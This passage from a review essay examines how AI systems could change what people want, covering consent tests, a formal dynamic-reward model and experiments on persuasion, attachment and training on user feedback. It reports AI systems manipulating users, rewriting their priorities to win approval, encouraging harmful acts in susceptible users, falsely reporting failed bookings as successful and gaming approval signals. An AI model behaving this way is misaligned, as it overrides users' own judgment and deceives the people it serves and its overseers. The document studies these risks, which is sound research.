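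Often people have no such preference. Few have considered whether they would mind an app changing their taste in music, and an assistant that asks them may create the opinion it then records. Silence isn't consent, but a rule against every change made without consent would forbid nearly all conversation. Philosophers who hold that bypassing a person's control can undermine her freedom face the same difficulty. De Marco reports that they agree to set aside insignificant changes, such as the effect of bad digestion on someone's attention. An assistant could likewise make small, easily reversed changes without asking, but need consent to change what someone cares about most. Small changes add up, however, so it would have to measure them from where the person started, not from last week.

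### Winning approval from a divided person

All these tests assume that there is one person who approves or doesn't. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on AI alignment, describes a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a process that turns what the parts want into action. An AI that learns how this process works may be able to raise approval by changing the balance between the parts. In the essay's example, someone asks an assistant to help her be more productive at work. Making her stop caring about friends, family, sport and art would probably make her more productive, at least for a time.

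To see how little this would take, suppose that a woman's decisions are like votes, in which her ambition has 40 votes, love of family 35 and love of sport 25. If her assistant suggests working at weekends, she turns it down by 60 votes to 40. The assistant then praises her work, reminds her of colleagues' promotions and says little about anything else. After some months her ambition has 55 votes and the other two share 45, so she now agrees to work at weekends.

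The assistant hasn't given her any new desires. If she reflects on her ambition, she will recognise it as hers, and it may be older than her marriage. De Marco's contrast between Paul and Judith doesn't easily cover this change either, because the assistant implanted nothing. It changed how much each of her desires counts when she decides, including when she decides whether to approve of the change.

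A system can even win her approval without changing her, by choosing when to ask. She may agree to weekend work out of ambition if it asks on a Monday after a success at the office, but refuse if it asks on a Friday evening with her children in the room. A fair test would be to ask her at several different times and count her consent only if she gave it consistently. This is close to Christman's requirement that reflection take place over a variety of conditions.

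The same essay shows what goes wrong when an assistant tries to serve the parts directly instead. A user asks for help choosing a holiday with her partner. The assistant works out that, with enough reflection, she would leave him, so it books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel that will split them up. It may be right about what she would conclude, but it hasn't given her the help she asked for.

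Meta-preferences don't reliably settle such conflicts. The essay argues that many different combinations of preferences and meta-preferences may be stable for the same person. The woman might love her work and be glad to be ambitious, or love her family and be glad not to be. She would see nothing to correct in either state, so an AI that looked only for a state she endorsed could move her to whichever was more convenient.

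### A test that uses consent and complaint

The most usable way to combine the two approvals is to let prior consent give permission and a later objection withdraw it. Before the influence begins, the person agrees on more than one occasion to a described kind of change and a described method. Afterwards she learns what the assistant did and why, and she can stop or reverse it if she objects. Her later approval counts for little unless it depends on concerns she had beforehand that the influence did not change. If, like Ulysses, she asked others in advance to ignore her objections for a time, the assistant should follow that request only within the limits she set.

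Kanwal and Tran also want people to reflectively endorse changes in their preferences, but this is only one of their requirements, which also include limits on manipulation. That seems wise, because a test that combines prior consent with later approval can't detect an influence that has affected everything a person uses to judge it. The test also takes the person's existing preferences as given, so someone whom injustice has already taught to want little may sincerely consent to wanting less.

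The test would allow the smoker's treatment and the piano lessons, and it would rule out what Martin's assistant did and the drug in the water. It would also forbid some changes that turn out well. Neither version of Alice had given her assistant permission to ease her out of her rules about food, though many people would want the anxious Alice to be free of hers. Her assistant could still tell her that the rules seem to be making her ill and offer to help her relax them, but it would have to leave her as she was if she refused.

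## Which version of the person an AI should satisfy: a formal model

A person may refuse a change beforehand and be glad of it afterwards, so a designer has to decide which answer counts. Anyone who trains an AI makes this decision, even without thinking about it, because training needs a score for everything the system does, and that score has to come from the person as she is at some particular time. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues proposed a mathematical model of the options.

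### A standard of evaluation that can change

The model extends the Markov decision process, which researchers commonly use to describe a system that makes one decision after another. An ordinary Markov decision process has four parts:

- the states s that the system may find itself in;
- the actions a that it can take;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
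- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives each such step a number.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Suppose Nora's assistant gets a reward of 10 each time it brings home butter from a shopping trip and 2 each time it brings home margarine. These rewards are fixed, so the assistant can raise its total only by finding butter more often.

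In the dynamic-reward version, or DR-MDP, an action can change Nora's standard of evaluation, θ, as well as her shopping. Each possible θ has its own reward function, R(θ; s, a, s′). The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.

Carroll and colleagues call θ a cognitive state because it covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. A designer would find the reward function for a given state by running the best available reward-learning method while the person is in that state. The result would reflect some things that hardly seem to be preferences. For example, someone who has just eaten breakfast gives a low score to being served another, and Carroll and colleagues don't think this should generally count as a change in her reward function. But current methods can't fully separate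 what a person wants from appetite, mood or a mistaken belief.

Each standard also scores steps that happen while the person holds a different standard. For example, Nora can judge now how good or bad it would be to be served margarine after she has come to love it. The model needs these judgements because people often care a good deal about what happens to them after they change.

In the formal model, the AI is assumed to know every standard a person could come to have and how each action would affect it. No real system knows this, but the assumption makes the results more worrying, since the difficulties would remain even if designers had perfect information about people.

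### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system then does nothing, he goes back to his original outlook, so it has to keep exposing him to keep him converted. Nothing else in the world changes. Bob scores each step as follows:

| | Do nothing | Expose Bob |
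|---|---|---|
| Original standard | 10 | −100 |
| Altered standard | −100 | 100 |

By his original standard, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist. By his altered standard, he always wants to see them, even when he no longer believes them.

Carroll and colleagues call a policy optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total score when θ scores every step. A case is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every standard the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because the best policy by his original standard is never to expose him, while the best by his altered standard is to expose him every time, including the first.

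To get a definite answer, the designer has to choose whose standard to use for scoring each step. After that, the problem is in principle no harder than an ordinary one. An ordinary Markov decision process can provably represent any such choice, if each state includes the whole history so far and the system receives its entire score at the end. This result doesn't show which standard the designer should choose.

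The table describes four of the options. Let R(θ, t) be the score that standard θ gives to what happens at step t. The system acts for n steps, numbered 0 to n − 1. The last two columns give Bob's totals over three steps if he starts with his original standard.

| Who scores the steps | Total score | Three steps of doing nothing | Three exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The self of each moment (real-time reward) | Σ R(θₜ, t) | 30 | 100 |
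| The last self (final reward) | Σ R(θₙ, t) | 30 | 300 |
| The first self (initial reward) | Σ R(θ₀, t) | 30 | −300 |
| One chosen self (privileged reward), if original Bob | Σ R(θₚ, t) | 30 | −300 |
| One chosen self (privileged reward), if altered Bob | Σ R(θₚ, t) | −300 | 300 |

### Scoring each moment by the self of that moment

It seems reasonable to let people judge each moment as they are at the time, since they are the ones living through it. When the system first exposes Bob, he still has his original standard and gives the exposure −100. He scores every later exposure by his altered standard and gives it 100. The total for n exposures is therefore

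−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

and the total for doing nothing is 10n. One exposure scores −100 against 10, and two score 0 against 20. With three, the totals are 100 and 30, so a system that plans for three steps or more will expose Bob from the start. Soothing Alice paid off over ten weeks for the same reason.

A defender of this objective can say that if the numbers are right, Bob gains far more than he loses and the system ought to convert him. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues answer that this argument depends on assuming both that the value of a period is the sum of the values of its moments and that a point from the original Bob is worth as much as a point from the altered Bob.

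The paper gives another example of why the second assumption matters. A person's original standard gives 5 to a step in which the AI does nothing and 0 to one in which it influences her. Her altered standard gives 25 to doing nothing and 20 to being influenced. By both standards, the AI should leave her alone. But if each step is scored by the standard she holds at the time, leaving her alone for two steps scores 5 + 5 = 10, whereas influencing her once and then doing nothing scores 0 + 25 = 25. The system therefore does what neither version of her wants, because the altered version gives everything a higher score. If the scores measured how good her life felt, one might still defend the influence. The paper instead favours respecting a judgement that all her selves share. I think this is right, because otherwise a system that can make its judge more generous has a reason to do so.

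The original Bob might protect himself by objecting more strongly. If he knew that the system would run for ten steps, he could score the first exposure at −1,000 instead of −100. Ten exposures would then total −100, which is less than the 100 points for doing nothing. But the altered Bob could respond by scoring each exposure at 1,000, and neither has any reason to stop there. The paper compares this to strategic voting, in which people misstate how much they care to get the result they want.

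### Letting the last self judge

It makes sense to ask for a person's judgment at the end, because people often understand an experience better once it is over. But if the AI can choose who that final self will be, the final self is the easiest to exploit. A single exposure is enough to convert Bob, and the converted Bob scores it at 100, whereas the original Bob would have scored doing nothing at 10. The original Bob's horror at the conversion is not counted. If each moment's self did the scoring, that horror would be enough to prevent the conversion, at least when the system runs for only one or two steps.

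This objective and real-time reward both resemble the satisfaction reading of "satisfy her preferences" because they let the AI choose which preferences it will have to satisfy. The object reading avoided that by holding the person's present desires fixed. Its closest counterpart here is to let the first self score everything.

### Letting the first self judge

This works for Bob. Every exposure scores −100 by his original standard, so the system leaves him alone. It works less well for Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. The designers learn what Charlie values when he signs up and train the chatbot to do well by those values over many simulated conversations. If he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking when he signs up, we can expect the chatbot to encourage them, even if he would have come to question them without it.

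Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They adapt the term from discussions of whether advanced AI could fix a whole society's values in place, and use it for a single person whom a system keeps at an earlier standard. The same thing would happen to Bob if the system began interacting with him after his conversion. It would keep exposing him, and if he happened to recover his original outlook, it would convert him again. Measuring his preferences again every month might not help, since he would probably ask for more of the same each time.

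Something similar may happen to many people at once. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) discusses recommender systems whose suggestions contaminate the data that later trains them. The contamination amplifies users' initial preferences, makes users more alike and serves them worse.

Even a system that serves the first self can have a reason to change the person. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he took up the life of a poet, he would be averse to it. An assistant that scores everything by his original ambition will get him writing and keep him at it. He is then unhappy, and each further step scores −10 by his new standard.

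Derek's case is less clear than Bob's. Derek accepted from the start that poetry might not make him happy, and some people would admire an assistant that held him to his ambition. But the original Derek expected at most to be unhappy while still wanting to be a poet, which is different from wishing he weren't one.

The paper's appendix gives another example of the same mechanism. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. If his assistant makes him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three, he will drink two. This fully satisfies his original standard. By his new standard he is worse off than when he started, at −5 instead of −1, because he still misses his target and now worries about it too. Under the object reading, an assistant can't count a new desire as a success, but it can still create one in order to satisfy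 the original desire.

Asking the last self doesn't reliably protect Derek either. The best policy under final reward is to encourage him until the last step and then stop, apparently because his old ambition returns by the time his last self judges the poetry, and he approves of all of it.

Carroll and colleagues also describe a cooking video game in which a robot and a person make onion soup together. The person enjoys some jobs more than others, and doing a job makes her like it more. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes carrying onions can enjoy the game more than someone who likes carrying plates. Suppose the person starts out caring only about plates. If each moment is scored by the preferences she has at that moment, the robot does best by blocking the plates until she gives up and starts carrying onions. If every moment is scored by her initial preferences,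 the robot does best by keeping her away from the onions. It would stop her from picking one up, even though this would help make the soup, because she might come to like carrying onions.

### Choosing one self in advance

A designer could instead pick the standard that seems best, whether or not the person has it at the start. For Charlie, this might be the outlook he would have after recovering. The chatbot would then help him reach it instead of holding him back.

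The most ambitious versions use a standard that no actual person holds. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The philosopher Roderick Firth had earlier suggested judging things as an ideal observer would, and was willing to require that the observer be omniscient. Bob could not enter either state, so he could not be asked what he would prefer in it.

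Carroll and colleagues don't object to the results if the designer chooses well. But they doubt that each person has one true reward function, and they think that even if there were one, designers would probably never have access to it. These doubts are a problem for a definition in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, which counts it as a failure of alignment when a system earns reward by acting against users' true preferences. That definition is easy to apply to Bob only once someone has specified which of his two standards is the true one.

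Choosing a good standard doesn't guarantee that the person will keep it, either. If the designer picks Derek's ambition, the assistant makes him a poet and he loses the ambition, as he does when the first self judges.

### How closely this describes real training

Carroll and colleagues argue that designers already make one of these choices implicitly when they use common training methods. A recommender system trained by reinforcement learning is typically rewarded for clicks and other engagement. Users click according to what they want at that moment, so this is close to real-time reward. Designers who first learn a person's preferences and then train a system to pursue them over a long period, as with Charlie's chatbot, are using something like initial reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences from behaviour, usually works in the same way.

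The original version of reinforcement learning from human feedback asked people to compare clips of an AI's behaviour after watching them. Their opinions could change as they watched, and they judged by the opinion they ended with, so the paper matches this method to final reward. By the same reasoning, a chatbot has an incentive to win its raters over with flattery or confident phrasing by the end of an answer.

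The matches are loose, as the paper acknowledges. For chatbots, the match depends largely on what counts as a step. If each word or part of a word is a step, the rater judges after the last one, and the training resembles final reward. If each complete reply is a step, the same training resembles an objective that covers only the next step.

The people who rate an AI system's answers are usually not its users. A system trained on raters' judgements has a direct incentive to influence the raters, and any effect on users depends on how similar they are to the raters. The formal model applies only if each rater is assumed to return to the same state of mind before reading the next answer, which the paper acknowledges stretches the idea of changing preferences.

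The comparison also assumes that what the system observes reveals the person's standard, that different people's standards change in the same ways, and that the training covers the full range of people and situations. When these assumptions fail, the system learns a mixture of many people's judgements at many different times. Carroll and colleagues think this amounts to choosing a privileged standard by accident, and they see no reason to expect an accidental choice to be a good one. Their suspicion seems fair and is a reason to test a particular product for influence on its users, but we can't infer from it how much influence the test would find.

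### The same numbers in a better story

Diana is tired and has been scrolling on the sofa for hours. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which will leave her energised, or do nothing, which will leave her tired. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When she is energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she will be tired and won't want a nudge.

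Diana's numbers and the effects of the actions are the same as Bob's, so the two cases are identical in the model. Yet many people who are appalled by what happens to Bob will think that the trainer should give Diana a push. Carroll and colleagues aren't certain that the trainer should, since Diana may have good reason to want to be left alone. Their argument requires only that the same action could be right for Diana and wrong for Bob.

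Suppose a system is equally likely to meet Bob or Diana, and decides what to do using only the scores and the transitions. It gets the same information in either case, so it does the same thing. If it influences neither of them, Diana stays on the sofa, but if it influences both, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist.

Giving some weight to each self, as Pettigrew proposes, doesn't escape this. Let w be the weight on the original standard and 1 − w the weight on the altered one. Each step of influence then scores

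−100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w

and each step of doing nothing scores

10w − 100(1 − w) = 110w − 100

Influence scores higher whenever w is below 20/31, or about 65 percent. With equal weights, the system converts Bob and gets Diana off the sofa, and with 70 percent of the weight on the original standard, it does neither. To treat them differently, the designer would need to use different weights, for a reason that comes from outside the model.

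This matters for any attempt to distinguish satisfying a preference from tampering with it. Alice's two versions suggested that a sequence of requests, influence and approval can look good or bad depending on the story around it. The cases of Bob and Diana show that more precise measurement wouldn't remove the problem. A designer could know exactly how strongly each self approves or objects at every step and still not know which of the two cases she was facing.

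### Whether a richer model would help

The natural objection is that the numbers leave out how Bob's and Diana's changes came about, and that a model that included this would distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues answer that designers can't expect to find every morally relevant fact and express it as a reward, so a system may well learn the same numbers for cases that deserve different treatment. This is a good warning about practice, but it doesn't show that a fuller description couldn't separate the cases, and Carroll and colleagues suggest one way to extend their model.

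At present, Bob can object to being changed only through his score for the act that changes him. The extension would let him score the move from θ to θ′ directly, so his meta-preferences would be represented separately. Suppose he gives −500 to becoming a conspiracy theorist, on top of his −100 for the first exposure, while the tired Diana gives 0 to becoming energised. The two cases now have different numbers. But if the designer adds Bob's −500 to the real-time total, exposure still scores higher than doing nothing once the system runs for at least eight steps, instead of three. Eight exposures total 600 − 500 = 100, compared with 80 for doing nothing. A system that runs for that long will convert Bob at the first step, despite his objection.

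Kanwal and Tran, who build on the dynamic-reward model, treat meta-preferences as limits on what the system may do, which later gains can't outweigh. They think the original model leaves too much out, because it gives no guidance on how to evaluate a change in preferences, and its most cautious objective would often have the system do nothing. Among other additions, they propose a limit on the total conflict over time between the layers of a person's preferences, from passing wants to lasting values.

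This seems to distinguish Bob from Diana. Kanwal and Tran suggest several technical measures of conflict, but a simple one is the difference between how often each of two layers would choose a given option. Suppose Diana's passing wants favour exercise 10 percent of the time and her longer-term commitments favour it 80 percent of the time, a gap of 70 points. If she stays on the sofa for ten steps, the gaps add up to 700. If a nudge at the first step raises her wants to 80 percent and they stay there, the total is 70. For Bob, suppose both layers start out favouring conspiracy theories 5 percent of the time, and exposure raises his passing wants to 90 percent. Leaving him alone produces no conflict, while exposing him for ten steps produces nine gaps of 85 points, or 765. A limit of 200 on the total would allow the nudge and forbid the exposure.

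The result is less reassuring than it first seems. Kanwal and Tran's limit covers all the conflict in a person's life, whatever caused it, so it would also forbid the trainer to leave Diana alone, even if she asked it to. And it protects Bob only if exposure changes his wants without changing his commitments to match. If both came to favour conspiracy theories 90 percent of the time, the conflict would vanish and the system could proceed.

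Their requirement of reflective endorsement has the same weakness. It measures how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events, judged by her final preferences, and the altered Bob isn't dissatisfied at all. Kanwal and Tran would also limit how far a system can shift a person's preferences and beliefs. A strict enough limit would protect Bob, but it would also stop the trainer if Diana's preferences had to move just as far.

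Their separate record of a person's beliefs is more promising. If the conspiracy theories are false, exposure has made Bob's beliefs less accurate, and nothing comparable has happened to Diana. Carroll and colleagues agree that modeling beliefs separately is important where possible. They add that the designer would still have to choose an objective that gives the AI nothing to gain from misleading people, for example by scoring each step as the person would if her beliefs were correct.

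But correcting for false beliefs addresses only some changes in preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the use of better-informed preferences a partial solution, because informed preferences can also change through drift, deliberate choice or a transformative experience. In those cases, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. If Alice understands the risks of her diet as well as ever but no longer minds them, a record of her beliefs will show no error.

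The designer therefore has to know what caused a change, as well as what the person believed before and after it. *Moral Change or Noise* reaches this conclusion about people whose moral judgements shift as they consider more cases. If they are working out what they think, an AI should follow their later judgements. If their preferences are still forming, it should show them more cases before settling on anything. Methods that treat inconsistent answers as noise could discard the judgements the person had thought hardest about.

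A richer model could record much of this, including who started a change, whether the person could have stopped it and whether anyone deceived her. Ammann's account of legitimate change uses the first two. The model would still need a rule for which features count and how much. Kanwal and Tran also don't fully avoid the old choice between selves. Their system tries to maximise the person's true well-being, which they say can't be directly observed, so their model still rests on a privileged standard, and the limits guard against mistakes about it.

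Even so, a small addition to the model, a record of what each person has requested, can separate cases that the original treats as one. Suppose Diana told the trainer last week, when she was rested, to nudge her whenever she spent an hour on the sofa and to ignore her complaints for ten minutes, while nobody asked Bob anything. Their scores could still be identical at every step, but the record would give the system a reason to nudge Diana that it didn't have for exposing Bob.

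## Evidence that AI systems change what people want

In the formal model, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist because Carroll and colleagues wrote that into the example. It takes experiments to find out whether AI systems do anything similar to real people. Discussions of the evidence often run three claims together:

1. Talking to an AI can change people's attitudes, such as their opinion of a government policy.
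2. AI can change people's desires, so that they want different things from before.
3. A system trained to satisfy people learns to change their desires, because that is easier than giving them what they want.

Each claim could be true without the next. If a chatbot persuades a woman that a universal basic income would push up rents, she may turn against the policy while still wanting poor people to be able to afford a home. If people who talk to a chatbot every day come to want its company, their desire may be a side effect that nobody rewarded the system for producing.

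### Attitudes

There is strong evidence that AI can change attitudes, at least in conversations arranged for that purpose. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Further training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive and different prompts up to 27 percent, while tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate, so some people may have changed their minds because of false claims.

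*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people exchanged messages with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The AI was more persuasive than the human experts.

Experiments like these guarantee a persuasive conversation, but in daily use the subject has to come up first. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied this more realistic situation in a preregistered experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two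 groups used the ordinary version, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would shift the result by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and the open conversation would shift it by about 21.

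The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to make it come up more often. This rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, which was still only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations among people who did see the argument, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a whole conversation. People in the group given covert arguments rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less inclined to keep using it.

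This is reassuring about secret political campaigns, but less so about an assistant like Clara's, which never had to wait for climbing to come up because she kept asking for climbing trips. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Opinions of social media moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

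### Values and choices

Moral values seem closer to desires than policy opinions do. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above the middle of the nine-point scale and raise those below it. On average, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Both changes were still there two weeks later.

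Extreme ratings often drift towards the middle when people give them a second time, which would look like persuasion here. Teng and colleagues report ruling this out, but the sample was small. People can also judge nepotism less harshly without wanting more of it, and their views on how severely to punish the offenders changed little and inconsistently.

An AI can shift people's values without being instructed to. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything or argue for any values. The rest read a fixed text written by an AI. Afterwards, those who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal success and independence relative to their obligations to others, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard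 deviations. The difference had disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone considered without AI.

Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting values from the ones that are active while she is making a judgement, and only the active ones seem to have changed. The change could still matter a good deal if she makes a decision at that moment. It could also mislead an assistant that measures people's preferences straight after talking to them, because it would record a temporary emphasis as what they want.

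In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 participants read requests from an imaginary user, such as for a fitness tracker within a certain budget or advice about a quarrel with a friend. Participants rated four options, one good and three harmful, before and after talking to an AI agent. Some talked to a neutral agent, and others to one with secret instructions to push a particular harmful option.

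In the emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 percent of cases with the manipulative agent and 12.8 percent with the neutral one. For purchases, Sabour and colleagues report rates of 62.3 and 35.8 percent in their summary but 61.4 and 28.3 percent in their results. The gap between the two agents is large in both sets of figures. Giving the manipulative agent a list of psychological tactics made little difference to how often people switched.

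The participants' preferences may have changed without their desires changing. The request specified what the imaginary user needed, so a participant who came to favour a tracker with hidden subscription fees had probably made a mistake about which tracker met those needs. Like the man who was about to mix petrol with his tonic, she would probably change her mind if she learned the truth. The emotional dilemmas are less clear, because someone might come to prefer venting her anger to mending a friendship without being wrong about what either would achieve.

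### Desires and attachment

Few experiments have measured what people want over weeks of using an AI. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, because they measured wanting separately from liking. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

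At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with a warm version reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended than people with a cold one, and this gap grew over the month. They also finished 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their initial inclination. In a separate group who had only one conversation, warmth had no detectable effect on that inclination a month later. A month with a warm version did not detectably improve people's emotional or social health.

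This is good evidence that an AI can strengthen a desire, although how good depends partly on what a desire is. On the action-based theory, these people wanted AI companionship more, because they were more disposed to seek it. The evidence is weaker on the pleasure-based theory, because they enjoyed the conversations less over time.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23.0 percent of people came to want the AI more while liking it less over the month, which they regard as a sign of dependency. But that is below the roughly 28 percent expected if the two changes were unrelated, since about 68 percent of people came to want the AI more and about 41 percent came to like it less. The comparison between versions is more informative, with about one extra person showing the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. However, "wanting" here means sadness at the end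 of conversations, which rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI.

Flattery may also change whose advice people want. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) reported a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans, who discussed personal matters with an AI that agreed with them, a neutral AI or one that challenged them, or used no AI. People generally preferred advice from friends and family to advice from AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the agreeable AI than among those who used the neutral one. Users of the agreeable AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people.

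Feeling understood by the AI statistically accounted for more than half of the change in whose advice people wanted. So they may have wanted all along to be understood, and come to prefer the AI because their belief about where to find understanding changed.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. They felt closer to it each day, whether or not it had any information about them. In two of the three groups, people became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. But everyone in the study used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the chatbot caused this or whether five days of thinking about difficult relationships would have done the same.

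Evidence over longer periods is weaker still. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, of whom 439 answered again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But these users chose to use chatbots, perhaps because their friendships were already failing. The survey also measured users' well-being rather than what they wanted.

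### Whether systems learn to change people

According to the formal model, a system will influence people when doing so raises its score. Early tests of this prediction used simulated people. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans had a standard learning algorithm recommend media to simulated users, and it learned to make recommendations that changed which content they preferred.

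In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues scored a simulated recommender against the preferences it had produced in its users and against the preferences they started with. It scored 7.49 on the produced preferences and −0.08 on the initial ones. A version with a penalty for shifting preferences scored 5.28 and 6.21, respectively. These simulations show that an algorithm will change preferences if it can and is rewarded for doing so. They don't show that the method works on people, because researchers decided how the simulated users would respond.

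In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a language model with ordinary safety training and trained it further to win approval from users simulated by other language models. In conversations resembling therapy, some of these users approved when the model encouraged them to take drugs or steal. Even when only 2 percent of users responded this way, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

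The susceptible users already wanted to do these things, so the model encouraged their desires rather than creating them. A different experiment by Williams and colleagues is closer to the case of the butter and the margarine. A user asks the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also sometimes discouraged the trip, with remarks such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking instead.

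Here a system that couldn't give people what they asked for learned to influence whether they wanted it, as the third claim predicts. But the travellers were simulated, and real ones might respond differently, for example by packing an umbrella. Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, which should increase the reward for influencing people. The training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm, so it was not a good test of whether planning further ahead increases harm.

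Later work with real users supports parts of the claim. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to earn heart-shaped "Love" reactions. In a live test, the most strongly trained version earned 28 percent more of these reactions than a version without this training. Heavy training could also make the model repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give hearts when they end a conversation warmly, so the model had learned to exploit the measure of satisfaction by prompting them with these lines. That doesn't mean its users wanted anything new.

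*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, lead her to judge by values that weren't her own, or make her act against her values. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe problem, and it appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In separate data on user feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three effects got more approval than average. Training on approval could therefore encourage such conversations. However, the study measured only potential effects, and users may sometimes have good reason to want an assistant to decide for them.

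A system could also change people's desires without being rewarded for it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their AI styles, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the agreeable one. Kirk and colleagues found that moderately warm models had the strongest effect on attachment, and that models released between 2023 and 2025 had been getting warmer. If developers select whatever people like in a first conversation, they may end up with systems that make people want more conversations. This change in desire would be a by-product of selection, which is a different problem from a system learning to change desires because satisfying them is hard. Removing the reward for later satisfaction might prevent that learning but still allow the by-product.

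### How to tell whether a desire has changed

Suppose Nora used to ring her brother about trouble at work, and after a month with an AI assistant she asks it instead. She may no longer want her brother's advice, but there are other explanations, and each would need a different test.

| What may have changed | Why she asks the assistant | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Her beliefs | She thinks her brother is too busy | Tell her that he isn't |
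| Her mood | She is low and can't face a long call | Ask her again on other days |
| Her habits | She opens the app without thinking | Have her go without it for a month |
| What she sees | The app offers help before she thinks of ringing him | Offer her both options equally prominently |
| Her desire | She would rather have the assistant's advice | See whether she still chooses it after the other tests |

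The first and last rows are hard to separate if, as Gregory suggests, a desire is a belief about reasons. Even then, we can distinguish a belief about whether her brother is free from a belief about whose advice is worth having.

When a recommender system changes what people watch, it is easy to mistake this for a change in what they want. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports an experiment that divided Netflix users into eight groups of about a million and, for five weeks, showed each group more of one kind of title, such as films or unscripted shows. If people watch more films because films are at the top of the screen, their taste in films may not have changed.

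A lasting change in behaviour does not necessarily show that people's tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a temporary campaign on a platform that changed how much people used it long after the campaign ended. The evidence suggested that the effect lasted because the recommender had learned from what users did during the campaign and adjusted what it showed them. A researcher who looked only at the users' behaviour might have concluded that the campaign had changed their tastes.

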